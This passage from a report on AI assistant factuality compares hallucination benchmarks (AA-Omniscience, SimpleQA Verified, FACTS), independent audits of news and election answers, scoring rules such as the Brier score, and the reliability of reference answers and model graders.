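The net score uses a penalty of 1, so its threshold is 50 percent. When the test came out in November 2025, only three of the 36 models scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus came first with 4.8, followed by GPT-5.1 and Grok 4. The table shows four of the launch results. The net scores of the last two models in it were calculated from their other figures.

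| Model, November 2025 | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | just above 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | about −6 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | about −10 |

Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate of all the models, but its accuracy was low. GPT-5 was close to the top on accuracy but too often answered when it should have admitted ignorance. At least among models whose size is public, larger ones tended to answer more questions correctly without being any better at abstaining when they lacked the answer.

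The leading model also varied by subject. Artificial Analysis' launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), reported that Claude 4.1 Opus did best in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 led in business, while Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Grok 4 Fast, a smaller model, came sixteenth overall but seventh in science. Knowing the overall winner would have been little help to someone choosing an assistant for medical questions, so a public rating should report subjects separately as long as it has enough questions in each.

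Scores have risen a lot since then. In early September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page listed GPT-6 Astra first with a net score of 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 second with 43. In October the company replaced the test with version 1.1, which leaves out questions that had become too easy. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page warns that most models score lower as a result, although they haven't got worse. On 1 November, the leaders were Gemini 4 Carbon with 54, Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46, three points above its September score despite the harder questions. A rater that keeps a long-term record would have to score old and new models on the same questions whenever it revises the test, or readers will mistake the effect of a new test for a change in the assistants.

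### How the choice of measure changes the winner

Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy in November 2026, at 68 percent. Since its net score was 46, it must have got about 22 percent of the questions wrong, which leaves 10 percent that it declined or answered partially. Its hallucination rate was therefore 22/32, or about 69 percent, meaning that when it didn't know something, it usually gave a wrong answer.

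Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of only 11 percent. These figures imply that it got about 59 percent of the questions right and 5 percent wrong, and declined or partly answered more than a third. The table shows what the two models would score at different penalties if their answers stayed the same.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Model that always abstains |
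|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68 | 59 | 0 |
| 1 | 46 | 54 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 45 | 0 |
| 9 | −130 | 18 | 0 |

Fable scores higher if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about half a point, and Carbon scores higher if the penalty is larger. Fable's extra correct answers may be worth its errors for brainstorming or for a user who will check every answer, but Carbon looks much safer for a user who won't. Fable might abstain more if told that errors carried a large penalty, so the bottom rows may overstate its disadvantage.

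Ranking by hallucination rate gives a third winner, Gemini 4 Argon, with 4 percent. But Argon wasn't in the top three on net score, so it can't have got much more than 48 percent of the questions right. In September, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1 percent. It has about one billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which is tiny by current standards. A model that small can hardly have been able to answer many of the questions, so it presumably declined most of them. OpenAI points out that recognizing its limits can be easier for a model with little knowledge. A model with no Māori can simply decline a question in Māori, while a model with some Māori has to judge whether it has enough to answer.

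The net score can also reward silence too much. A model that declined every question would score zero, which would have placed it fourth of 36 at the launch. No real model did this, and even the most cautious attempted 42 percent of the questions. Jackson and colleagues considered lowering the penalty to half a point, so that a model that answers everything and is right half the time would score 25 instead of zero. That would reduce the advantage of silence, but it would also lower the threshold for answering to a one-in-three chance of being right and encourage assistants to give answers they rate as probably false. It seems better to keep the current penalty and publish accuracy beside the net score, because a model that never answers has an accuracy of zero.

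Artificial Analysis publishes a tenth of the questions and keeps the rest private, so that developers can't train models on the whole test. Models trained heavily on the public part should score higher on it than on the private part. For the 86 models tested when version 1.1 came out, scores on the two parts had a correlation of 0.991, and the public scores averaged 0.2 points lower. This is good evidence against widespread cheating with the public questions, though a single model could still be an exception.

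The test has other limitations. All the questions are in English, and many of the sources come from English-speaking countries. GPT-5 wrote the questions, so their wording could favour OpenAI's models. Since the designers chose hard questions, Fable's 22 percent of wrong answers isn't an estimate of how often it misleads people in everyday use.

### Stated confidence and the Brier score

A threshold test shows only whether an assistant chose to answer. At a penalty of 1, it scores a claim the assistant is 51 percent sure of the same way as one it is 99 percent sure of. A rater can learn more by asking for a probability with every answer.

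An assistant is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80 percent of the claims it makes with 80 percent confidence should be true. The idea comes from weather forecasting.

Calibration alone doesn't show how useful an assistant's stated confidence is. Suppose two assistants each make 100 claims, 60 of which are true. The first states 60 percent confidence every time. The second states 90 percent for 50 claims, of which 45 are true, and 30 percent for the other 50, of which 15 are true. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the second helps a user decide which claims to trust.

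The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, reflects both qualities. For each claim, the rater takes the stated probability, subtracts 1 if the claim is true or 0 if it is false, and squares the result. The score is the average of these squares, so lower is better. A true claim made with 90 percent confidence adds (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01, while a false one adds 0.9², or 0.81. An assistant that always says 50 percent scores 0.25. In the example, the first assistant scores 0.24 and the second 0.15.

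The Brier score also makes honesty the best policy. Suppose an assistant believes that a claim has a 70 percent chance of being true. If it says 70 percent, its expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21. If it exaggerates and says 90 percent, the expected score is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81, or 0.25, which is worse. Understating its confidence at 50 percent also gives 0.25. In general, if the assistant believes p and states q, its expected score is

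p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term doesn't depend on what the assistant says, and the first is smallest when q equals p. Statisticians call a scoring rule "proper" if nobody can improve their expected score by misstating their belief.

Many natural-looking rules are not proper. If the rater averaged the differences without squaring them, the assistant in the example would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying 70 percent and 0.30 for claiming to be certain, so it should always claim certainty. Counting right answers has a similar fault, because it ignores how sure the assistant is.

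The Brier score is related to the penalties described earlier. Suppose an assistant is tested at every threshold t from 0 to 100 percent, and answers only if its stated confidence is above t. If the points at each threshold are multiplied by 1 − t, a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t. Averaged over all thresholds, the points the assistant loses by answering wrongly or withholding a right answer are exactly half its Brier score. A rater who doesn't know how much errors matter to different users can therefore use the Brier score as a summary of all the thresholds. But because it weights every threshold equally, it isn't a good guide for someone who cares only about drug doses.

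The main difficulty is that assistants rarely state probabilities in ordinary conversation. Kalai and colleagues note how odd it would sound for an assistant to say it was "1/365 certain" of someone's birthday. A rater can ask for a number in the test, but the number may not match the tone of the answer users normally see. An assistant could give a claim a 60 percent chance in the test and still state it flatly to users. The Brier score would reward its honesty in the test, but users would see no sign of the doubt. A threshold test of ordinary answers is cruder but closer to what users experience.

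### SimpleQA and FACTS

OpenAI released SimpleQA, an older test than AA-Omniscience, in late 2024 because models had become too good at earlier quizzes. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) reports that GPT-4o and the Claude models of the time got less than half of its questions right. SimpleQA grades answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted, but many developers quote only the accuracy. Kalai and colleagues say its designers did not intend this.

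The original questions had serious flaws, and Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, cut them from 4,326 to 1,000. Of the originals, 119 asked when towns in Colombia were founded. Others had wrong reference answers or sources that disagreed. The team also allowed a margin of error for most numbers, so that a model would no longer be marked wrong for answering that 8,333 UN volunteers had served in 2019 when the reference answer was 8,282. This change alone raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 56.5 to 58.4. The team then removed the easiest questions, which lowered the score to 55.6. The answers came from the same model throughout, so differences of two or three points between tests are weak evidence about the assistants.

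The main score in SimpleQA Verified is an F1, like the one for long answers, but it combines the share of all questions that the model got right with the share of attempted questions that it got right. The penalty for guessing is mild. If N is the number of questions, A the number attempted and c the number correct, then F1 = 2c / (N + A). One more attempt raises the expected score if the chance of being right is more than half the current F1. A model with an F1 of 0.56 therefore gains by guessing whenever it is more than 28 percent sure, while a weaker model with an F1 of 0.20 gains whenever it is more than 10 percent sure.

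The results from September 2025 show the difference this makes. Claude Opus 4 attempted only 36 percent of the questions. It got 19 percent of all questions right, or 54 percent of those it tried, and came seventh of 13 models on F1. GPT-4o attempted 97 percent, got 34 percent right, and came fifth. With a penalty of 1, Claude Opus 4 would have scored about +3 and risen to fourth place, while GPT-4o would have scored about −28. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first on both measures. All of these models now have successors. In tests by Kalai and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro reached 71 percent accuracy on the original SimpleQA.

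Google's FACTS suite covers more than memory. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, combine four tests:

- *Parametric* asks closed-book questions whose answers are in Wikipedia.
- *Search* lets the model use a search tool.
- *Grounding* checks whether a long answer sticks to a document that the model has received.
- *Multimodal* asks about images.

The overall FACTS score is the average accuracy on its four tests. In December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro led with 68.8, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro with 62.1 and GPT-5 with 61.8. Gemini 3 Pro scored 84 on Search and 76 on Parametric but only 46 on Multimodal, and it scored lower than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro on Grounding. Google built both FACTS and SimpleQA Verified, and its models came first in both. This doesn't prove bias, since Gemini 4 Carbon also leads Artificial Analysis' test, but a public rating would be more convincing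 from a body that doesn't sell one of the rated products.

The Multimodal test combines completeness and correctness in another way. An answer counts as accurate only if it includes the essential facts and contradicts nothing in the reference list, the image or common knowledge. One model gave all four essential facts about a mural but failed because it said the artist's signature was in white inside the painting, when it was in black below the painting. Grok 4 covered the essential facts in 58 percent of its answers but avoided contradictions in only 32 percent. It did both in 26 percent, which was its accuracy score. This strict standard prevents an assistant from hiding an error among many true statements, but it treats a wrong detail about a signature as seriously as a wrong answer to the main question.

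The overall FACTS score averages accuracies without separating errors from abstentions, which is the weakness Kalai and colleagues describe. Claude 4.5 Opus got 31 percent on Parametric, compared with 56 percent for GPT-5, but it could have learned fewer of the facts, declined more often, or both. On Search the two models were much closer, at 73 and 78 percent. The two tests use different questions, so comparing their scores doesn't show how much searching helps. Haas and colleagues give more direct evidence, having found that models with search tools got nearly everything right on SimpleQA Verified. Most of the figures from closed-book tests therefore reflect what a model has memorized, and an assistant that searches the web before answering may have a very different error rate.

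## What audits of real assistants find

AA-Omniscience and SimpleQA put short, hard questions to models that can't search the web. Other auditors have asked assistants things people want to know, such as when to register to vote or how many people died in an earthquake. One found a clear factual error in 5 percent of answers, while another found a significant problem in 45 percent. Much of that gap probably arises because the auditors asked different questions and counted different things as errors.

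### The same questions every day

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, published its first benchmark of AI assistants in October 2026. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes how its staff put the same 22 questions to leading models every day for ten weeks. Some were simple factual questions, and others concerned contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. A Turkish news report on the findings, TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, names the five assistants as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. Full Fact's team marked the answers by hand on five criteria:

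- *factuality*: the claims are true and represent the evidence fairly;
- *transparency*: the assistant cites good sources, admits uncertainty and separates fact from opinion;
- *timeliness*: the information is current, or the assistant recognises that it may not be;
- *consistency*: the same question gets materially the same answer on different days and in different words;
- *civic responsibility*: answers on democratic questions are balanced and don't amplify misinformation.

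Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the central falsehood that some of the sensitive questions invited. The assistants had more trouble with facts that change. On 15 September, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Several assistants gave £8.86 as the weekly payment to asylum seekers, a rate that £9.95 had replaced in June 2025. When the researchers asked when England had last won a major football trophy, several models gave the right answer, 2025, on some days and 2022 on others. (The women's team won the European Championship in both years.)

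Gemini made another error on 4 August, when it said that 12,210 people had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of 2026. Full Fact worked out that Gemini had correctly subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals from 14,526, the total up to 1 August, but the result still included the people who arrived on 1 August.

Several models also described rules that apply in one part of the UK as if they applied to all of it. Chris Morris, who runs Full Fact, said the main problem was that correct, outdated and wrong answers all came in the same confident tone.

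Asking every day reveals changes that a single test would miss. An auditor who asked the football question once would have marked some assistants right or wrong depending on the day. But if all five assistants answered every day, the roughly 7,700 answers would still cover only 22 questions, all chosen for a British audience. An assistant with one outdated figure could get the same question wrong 70 times. The benchmark is therefore better at showing how answers vary than at estimating how often an assistant is wrong in general. Consistency should also be rated alongside the other criteria, because an assistant that gives the same wrong answer every day is still consistent.

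### News answers judged by journalists

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran a much broader audit with the BBC. For their report, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They asked a shared set of 30 news questions, drawn from real audience questions, in 14 languages. Many also added questions of local interest, which brought the total to 3,113, but the main percentages come from 2,709 answers to the shared questions.

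Journalists rated each answer on accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and whether the assistant had added its own opinions. For each criterion, they could report no issues, some issues or significant issues. They found at least one significant issue in 45 percent of answers, and an issue of any severity in 81 percent.

The 45 percent covers all significant issues, not only serious factual errors. Sourcing was the most common problem, with significant issues in 31 percent of answers, while 20 percent had significant issues of accuracy, which included misquotation. Gemini raised the overall figure, with a significant issue in 76 percent of its answers, mostly because of sourcing, compared with 37 percent for Copilot, 36 percent for ChatGPT and 30 percent for Perplexity. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini quoted a satirical radio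 segment as if it were evidence. The link it supplied led to a *Telegraph* video that contained none of the information.

Results also varied greatly by question. Excluding sourcing problems, journalists found significant issues in 48 percent of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war and 47 percent of those about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, but in only 9 percent of those about how many countries are hosting the 2026 World Cup. An auditor who asked only about breaking stories would have rated the same four assistants far worse than one who asked only about settled facts.

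The broadcasters began each question by asking the assistant to use their own material where possible. Few users do this, and it may have caused some of the sourcing errors, because the assistant had to find a suitable page from one particular broadcaster. The broadcasters also have a stake in the result, since they compete with assistants for audiences and want more control over how AI companies use their journalism. That is a reason for people outside the news industry to check a sample of the verdicts, though anyone can easily confirm many of the errors the broadcasters reported.

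### NewsBench

Forum AI, a start-up whose business is evaluating AI models, published *Introducing NewsBench* in May 2026. It reports on 12,542 answers that four assistants gave to 3,136 prompts about politics, foreign affairs, health, the economy and other subjects. AI judges graded the answers after Forum AI had adjusted the judges until they agreed with a panel of experts 86 percent of the time.

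About 30 percent of the answers contained at least one factual error. ChatGPT had the lowest error rate at 9 percent, followed by Gemini at 25, Claude at 41 and Grok at 43. Some of the errors were serious. Gemini gave the increase in Affordable Care Act health insurance premiums in Arkansas as 65 to 67 percent, when the approved average was about 22 percent. Claude attributed two quotations from Adelita Grijalva to Representative Raúl Grijalva, who had died months earlier. But answers also failed for small errors, such as a share price off by a few dollars or a market date off by a day.

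Forum AI also checked the answers for political bias and poor sources. On foreign policy, 35 percent of answers cited at least one outlet controlled by a foreign state. Claude even cited *Global Times*, a Chinese state tabloid, when asked what form of government the United States has. Claude had the best average score for source quality but still made errors in four out of ten answers.

The Straits Times reported in *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* that nearly 36 percent of answers about elections contained a factual error. Forum AI's figure of 90 percent for flawed election answers is much higher because it includes any answer that failed on any one of accuracy, bias or sources. Anthropic, which makes Claude, responded by asking to see the data.

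### Two audits of the same election

Just before the American midterm elections of November 2026, two organisations published error rates that appear to conflict. AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny* reports that Forum AI tested eight models and found a factual error in almost 40 percent of their answers about the election. Innovating for the Public Good, an American non-profit, found a clear factual error in 5.1 percent.

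The non-profit's researchers took common questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions, word for word, and asked them about 63 close races. Innovating for the Public Good's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) says they had collected 151,872 answers from seven services by late October. The error rates come from a sample taken that month. The rate depends on what counts as a failure:

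| What counts as a failure | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| A clear factual error, all questions | 5.1% |
| A clear error or a misleading claim, all questions | 10.9% |
| An outdated or inaccurate fact, questions on how to vote | 13.9% |
| An error that could cost someone their vote, questions on how to vote | 5.9% |

The last row is probably the most useful of the four for a voter. It includes answers that could lead someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step.

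The gap between 5 and 40 percent is hard to explain fully. As Infobae's *Casi el 40% de las respuestas de chatbots sobre las elecciones* (2026) points out, AFP didn't say how many questions Forum AI asked, how it scored the answers, or which models it tested beyond those in the examples. But if Forum AI counted errors as strictly as it did in May, its figure would include small slips that the non-profit may not have counted as clear errors.

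The two organisations' headlines differ, but both found that assistants did worse on questions about how to vote than on other election questions. Gemini told Forum AI's researchers that Pennsylvanians could request a postal ballot until election day, 3 November, but the deadline was a week earlier. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports a similar error in the non-profit's tests, where Claude gave registration deadlines in Michigan that were later than the real ones.

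The order of the assistants was also similar. On questions about how to vote, the non-profit found wrong or outdated information in one in three of Claude's answers, one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's. NewsBench had also put ChatGPT well ahead of Claude. Because the two methods differ, their agreement makes it less likely that the ranking comes from a quirk of either, although the gap could still change with the next version of either assistant. Claude models have ranked near the top of AA-Omniscience, which asks hard questions to be answered from memory, so doing well on that test evidently doesn't guarantee good answers about voting deadlines.

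### Benefits, taxes and other public services

People also ask assistants about benefits and family law, where a wrong answer can cost them money. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* describes an early-2026 study by the Open Data Institute, a British research body. The institute sent models more than 22,000 prompts, such as "How do I apply for universal credit?", and compared the answers with official government pages. Many answers were correct, but quality varied widely, especially on specialised or less common questions.

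Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, wrongly said that adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate requires a court order. Someone who believed this could spend money on a needless legal case. An open model from OpenAI wrongly told someone caring for an orphaned child that they could claim Guardian's Allowance only if the child had died.

The models tried to answer every question and rarely admitted not knowing something. Their answers were often long, made the key facts hard to find, and went beyond what the government pages said, which gave them more chances to be wrong. The institute also found that smaller models often did about as well as large ones and cost less. But several of the models it tested were small or old, so its examples are weak evidence about the assistants most people use.

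### Questions built around falsehoods

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tests whether assistants repeat false claims already in circulation. In August 2025, NewsGuard (2025) found that ten leading chatbots repeated them 35 percent of the time on average, up from 18 percent a year earlier. Over the same period, refusals to answer fell from 31 percent of cases to none, so the increase can't be read simply as a decline in accuracy.

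The share of answers that correctly rejected the falsehood rose from 51 to 65 percent. Whether the chatbots improved depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one loses L points, the average score per 100 questions went from 51 − 18L to 65 − 35L. The 2025 chatbots score higher only if L is less than about 0.8. If spreading a falsehood does at least as much harm as correcting one does good, the chatbots got slightly worse.

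Other auditors also noticed fewer refusals. The Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks* tested three chatbots on 100 questions about the 2024 British election, and Gemini often declined to answer. A year later, the broadcasters counted only 17 refusals across 3,113 questions. But refusals still occur on some subjects and in some languages. Innovating for the Public Good got a refusal, an error message or no answer to 14 percent of its voting questions in English and 32 percent of the same questions in Spanish.

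Assistants did well in a more recent test of this kind, for which NPR, the American public radio network, worked with NewsGuard to write questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reports that popular chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to spread them uncritically. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. The result fits Full Fact's finding that no model repeated the central falsehoods in its questions, but it doesn't establish that chatbots improved after NewsGuard's 2025 audit, because the false stories were different. AFP cites research by the Brennan Center, an American policy institute, in which chatbots rejected well-known conspiracy theories about elections even when the user kept pressing them.

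New falsehoods are harder, because there may be no reliable report for the assistant to find. In October 2026, a video that had probably been altered with AI appeared to show a former student accusing James Talarico, a candidate for the Senate in Texas, of sexual misconduct. When NewsGuard asked about it, Gemini, Copilot and Google's AI Overview repeated the accusation. AFP asked again after fact-checkers had widely debunked the video, and this time the tools cited the fact-checkers. Microsoft said that little reliable information had been available when NewsGuard asked. That may be a fair explanation, but an assistant can also say that it has found no confirmation. (In a separate trial, in which Full Fact asked about false claims just before publishing its articles on them, its staff recorded 39 major errors in five months.)

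The people who write such questions decide what counts as false. Just Facts, an American research group, wrote 100 questions on subjects such as abortion, immigration and guns to try to get paid versions of four chatbots to accept false claims associated with the left or the right. Rzeczpospolita's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude i Grok przyłapane na zmyślaniu. Badacze alarmują* reports that ChatGPT resisted 94 percent of the right-wing claims and 75 percent of the left-wing ones, while Grok resisted 73 percent of the right-wing claims and 84 percent of the left-wing ones. These differences could reflect biased chatbots or a biased choice of claims, and a reader would have to go through the questions to tell.

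The group's findings on sources are easier to confirm, because anyone can open a link, whatever they think about abortion. Of the 419 sources the chatbots cited, 104 were web pages that didn't exist, and another 77 didn't support the claim they were cited for.

### Why the figures differ so much

| Audit | Questions | Who or what judged the answers | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Fact, 2026 | 22, repeated daily | Full Fact's staff | Many accurate answers, with errors on changing facts |
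| EBU and BBC, 2025 | 30 news questions in 14 languages | Journalists | 45% had a significant issue, 20% one of accuracy |
| Forum AI, May 2026 | 3,136 prompts, mostly on news | AI judges | 30% had at least one factual error |
| Innovating for the Public Good, 2026 | Common searches about 63 races | The firm it commissioned | 5.1% had a clear factual error |
| NewsGuard, 2025 | Prompts about known falsehoods | NewsGuard's analysts | 35% repeated the falsehood |

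NewsGuard's 35 percent and Forum AI's 30 percent measure different things. NewsGuard deliberately picks subjects on which false claims are circulating, so its figure is useful for comparing chatbots or tracking how they handle propaganda, but it doesn't mean that a third of everyday answers are false. Questions from autocomplete are closer to everyday use, but they leave out the long, personal questions that people ask an assistant and wouldn't type into a search box.

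Some auditors type questions into the app, as a user would. Others send them automatically through a programming interface (API), which makes it practical to collect thousands of answers but may bypass the app's instructions, search tool or safeguards. Anthropic made this objection to the election audit, telling NPR that some of Claude's main safeguards might not have been active. Innovating for the Public Good told NPR that its internal study had found Claude's answers similar through both routes. Outside auditors could settle such disputes by publishing a comparison of the two routes with every rating.

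Search also affects accuracy, but it doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Models with a search tool score nearly perfectly on SimpleQA, where each question has a stable answer that somebody has already written down. The answers in the election audit averaged about ten citations each, yet many still gave wrong deadlines. An assistant has to find a page and also notice if it is old or concerns another state.

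The quality of the material an assistant works from matters a great deal. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes an experiment in which models judged claims with and without summaries of relevant articles from PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site. The best version scored 0.90 out of 1 with the summaries, compared with 0.27 without them. This result is optimistic because a fact-checker's summary may come close to giving the model the answer. Still, it suggests that raters test different skills when they supply good documents than when they leave the assistant to search for itself.

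Severity probably explains a large part of the remaining differences. A simple count of factual errors gives equal weight to naming the wrong prime minister and including one extra day of boat arrivals. The broadcasters found some issue in 81 percent of answers and a significant issue in 45 percent, so the cut-off matters a lot. A rating would be easier to interpret if it gave at least two figures, one for any error and one for errors that could lead a reasonable user to a bad decision.

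### From false claims to faulty answers

Most of these audits grade whole answers, while methods such as VeriScore grade individual claims, so the same assistant can look excellent on one measure and poor on the other.

Suppose that 2 percent of an assistant's claims are false, that each answer contains 20 claims, and that errors occur independently. The chance that a given claim is true is 0.98, and the chance that all 20 are true is 0.98 multiplied by itself 20 times, or 0.67. The other 33 percent of answers contain at least one error. In general, if a share e of claims is false and an answer contains n claims, the share of answers with an error is

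1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

Longer answers are therefore much more likely to fail:

| Share of claims that are false | 5 claims per answer | 20 claims | 50 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2% | 10% | 22% |
| 2% | 10% | 33% | 64% |
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 92% |

When a rating counts whole answers, an assistant could improve its score by giving shorter ones without becoming more careful about what it says. But length alone probably can't explain the large differences in NewsBench. If ChatGPT and Claude made errors at the same rate per claim, Claude's answers would need five to six times as many claims as ChatGPT's to produce error rates of 41 percent for Claude and 9 percent for ChatGPT.

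The formula also assumes that errors are independent, which they often aren't. An assistant that says Keir Starmer is still prime minister may go on to describe his current policies and cabinet, so one outdated fact produces several false claims in the same answer. When errors cluster like this, fewer answers contain any. In the example, the average answer contains 0.4 false claims. The share of answers affected could be anywhere from 2 percent, if the false claims all occurred in answers that were entirely false, to 40 percent, if no answer contained more than one. An auditor should therefore count both false claims and the answers that contain them, instead of calculating one from the other.

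Someone who reads an entire answer before making a decision needs to know the chance that it contains an error. The error rate per claim is more useful to a developer trying to reduce errors or a rater comparing a terse assistant with a talkative one.

### Results that arrive late

An audit may describe assistants that people no longer use. In April 2026, the medical journal *BMJ Open* published an audit of health answers from models of early 2025. Developers had released newer models by then, so a patient couldn't use the audit to judge whether the assistant on their phone was reliable. The audit is still useful as a record of what people were told in early 2025, and its questions can be put to newer models.

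Results can change considerably within a year. The BBC published its first study of news answers in February 2025 and collected answers for its second in late May and early June. Counting only the BBC's ratings, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51 to 37 percent. The second study was already somewhat dated when it came out in October, because OpenAI had launched GPT-5 in August.

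The election audit was much faster. The non-profit published its October error rates on 26 October, in time for voters to see them, but held back its full methodology for a final report in November. Academic journals give reviewers time to examine the method, but the results go out of date in the meantime. A rating body could avoid choosing between speed and scrutiny by publishing and defending its method once, then releasing new results every few weeks. Full Fact has started along these lines. In *A benchmark for AI to build trust*, the charity promises to publish results in full, and it plans further reports over the next year.

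### What the developers know

All these auditors had to choose their own questions, because only developers can see what people ask assistants and how the assistants answer. Developers sometimes report error rates from real conversations in the technical documents released with a new model. In principle, these rates are the best evidence of how often an assistant misleads its users.

An outsider can't check such a figure, though. The conversations are private, and the developer picks the sample, the version, the search settings and the grader. The developer may also report only a relative improvement, without the error rates. "Forty percent fewer errors than the previous model" could mean a fall from 5 to 3 percent of answers or from 50 to 30 percent.

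Samples of conversations in which users reported an error are particularly easy to misread. Suppose that 5 percent of all answers are wrong, and that users report 2 percent of the wrong answers and 0.1 percent of the right ones. Out of 100,000 answers, users would report 100 wrong ones and 95 right ones, so about half of the reported answers would be wrong, ten times the true rate. The sample would also leave out the errors that nobody noticed, which are likely to do the most harm. A developer can still use it to test whether a new model avoids the old one's reported mistakes, but not to estimate how often either model is wrong.

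Journalists asked the companies about the audits, but the replies the journalists quoted contained no error rates. OpenAI told reporters it was continuing to reduce errors with newer models, and Microsoft told NPR it had improved Copilot's answers about elections. Campbell Brown, Forum AI's chief executive, complained that the companies are "essentially grading their own homework". She has a commercial interest in saying so, but the EBU and the BBC also want developers to publish results regularly for each language and country.

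Readers would have to take even regular figures on trust unless someone outside the company could choose the sample. Full Fact cites the head of Microsoft AI, who told the BBC that there is wide support for letting outside auditors examine AI companies' systems. He was talking about safety, but an auditor with that access could also draw a random sample of conversations, check the answers under strict privacy rules, and publish only the totals.

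## How far the grader can be trusted

An auditor with access to real conversations would still have to decide which answers were wrong. Four kinds of error can affect the score that the auditor publishes:

- *The reference answer is wrong.* The answer key contains a mistake or has gone out of date.
- *The grader misjudges.* The key is right, but the grader passes a false claim or rejects a true one.
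- *The sample is small.* The assistant happened to get unusually easy or hard questions.
- *The grader has an interest.* The person or company grading the answers gains if certain assistants do well or badly.

Asking more questions reduces the effect of chance, but it doesn't repair a faulty key or a biased grader.

### Wrong reference answers

When an answer key is wrong, assistants that share its mistakes score higher. If Full Fact had written a key in June 2026 and never updated it, then from July it would have marked assistants wrong for naming Andy Burnham as prime minister and right for naming Keir Starmer.

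Errors in the reference answers matter more as assistants improve. If 2 percent of the reference answers are wrong, an assistant that answers every question correctly will score 98 percent. An assistant that is wrong 2 percent of the time could appear to be wrong 4 percent of the time.

The University of Washington's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset* argues that a fixed set of human-written answers won't be a good enough standard for systems with humanlike expertise, and that someone may have to keep auditing and revising the answers. A rater could store a source and a date with each reference answer, and recheck the answer whenever several assistants disagree with it. It should also recheck a random sample of the other reference answers, or it will never find the mistakes that the assistants share with them. Whenever it changes a reference answer, it should rescore every assistant's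 saved answers.

In *MonperrusBench*, Martin Monperrus (2026) avoided the problem by asking roughly 30 models for a biography of himself, a subject he knew better than anyone, and marking the results. He found no errors in the answers of 13 models, but nine in Grok 4's, including awards he had never won. Even he may have made a mistake, because his paper gives GPT-4 eight errors in one place and seven in another. GPT-5 nano, one of the 13, wrote the shortest biography, which may have helped it avoid errors. The test also has only one subject and one question, so it is weak evidence of how accurate each model is in general.

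### What model graders get right and wrong

Monperrus then tested whether models could do the grading. He gave each judge model a biography and a list of the false statements he had found across all the biographies, and asked it to identify which ones appeared in that biography. Precision is the share of the judge's identifications that were correct, and recall is the share of known errors that it found.

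| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.29 |

The figures for the top three are consistent with a total of 88 errors. If that total is right, Gemini 3 Pro found 77 of them and raised one false alarm, while Claude Opus 4.5 found 81 but raised 32 false alarms. Gemini's count would therefore be about 11 percent too low and Claude's about 28 percent too high, although both graded the same text.

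An F1 of 0.93 is impressive, but the judges had a list of the errors to look for, so the test doesn't show that a good model can discover new ones. Gemini 3 Pro made four errors in the biography of Monperrus that it wrote. The test does show that a good model can recognise a known falsehood in new wording, which would be useful for checking whether an assistant has repeated an old mistake.

The AI judges in NewsBench had a harder task because they graded answers to thousands of different questions about the news. Forum AI's *We're Teaching AI to Think Like World-Class Experts* explains how the company develops its grading criteria. Its staff ask experts how they would assess an answer to a difficult political question and turn the discussion into written criteria. The experts then try the criteria on real answers, while the staff note where the criteria are unclear or reasonable experts disagree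 and then revise them.

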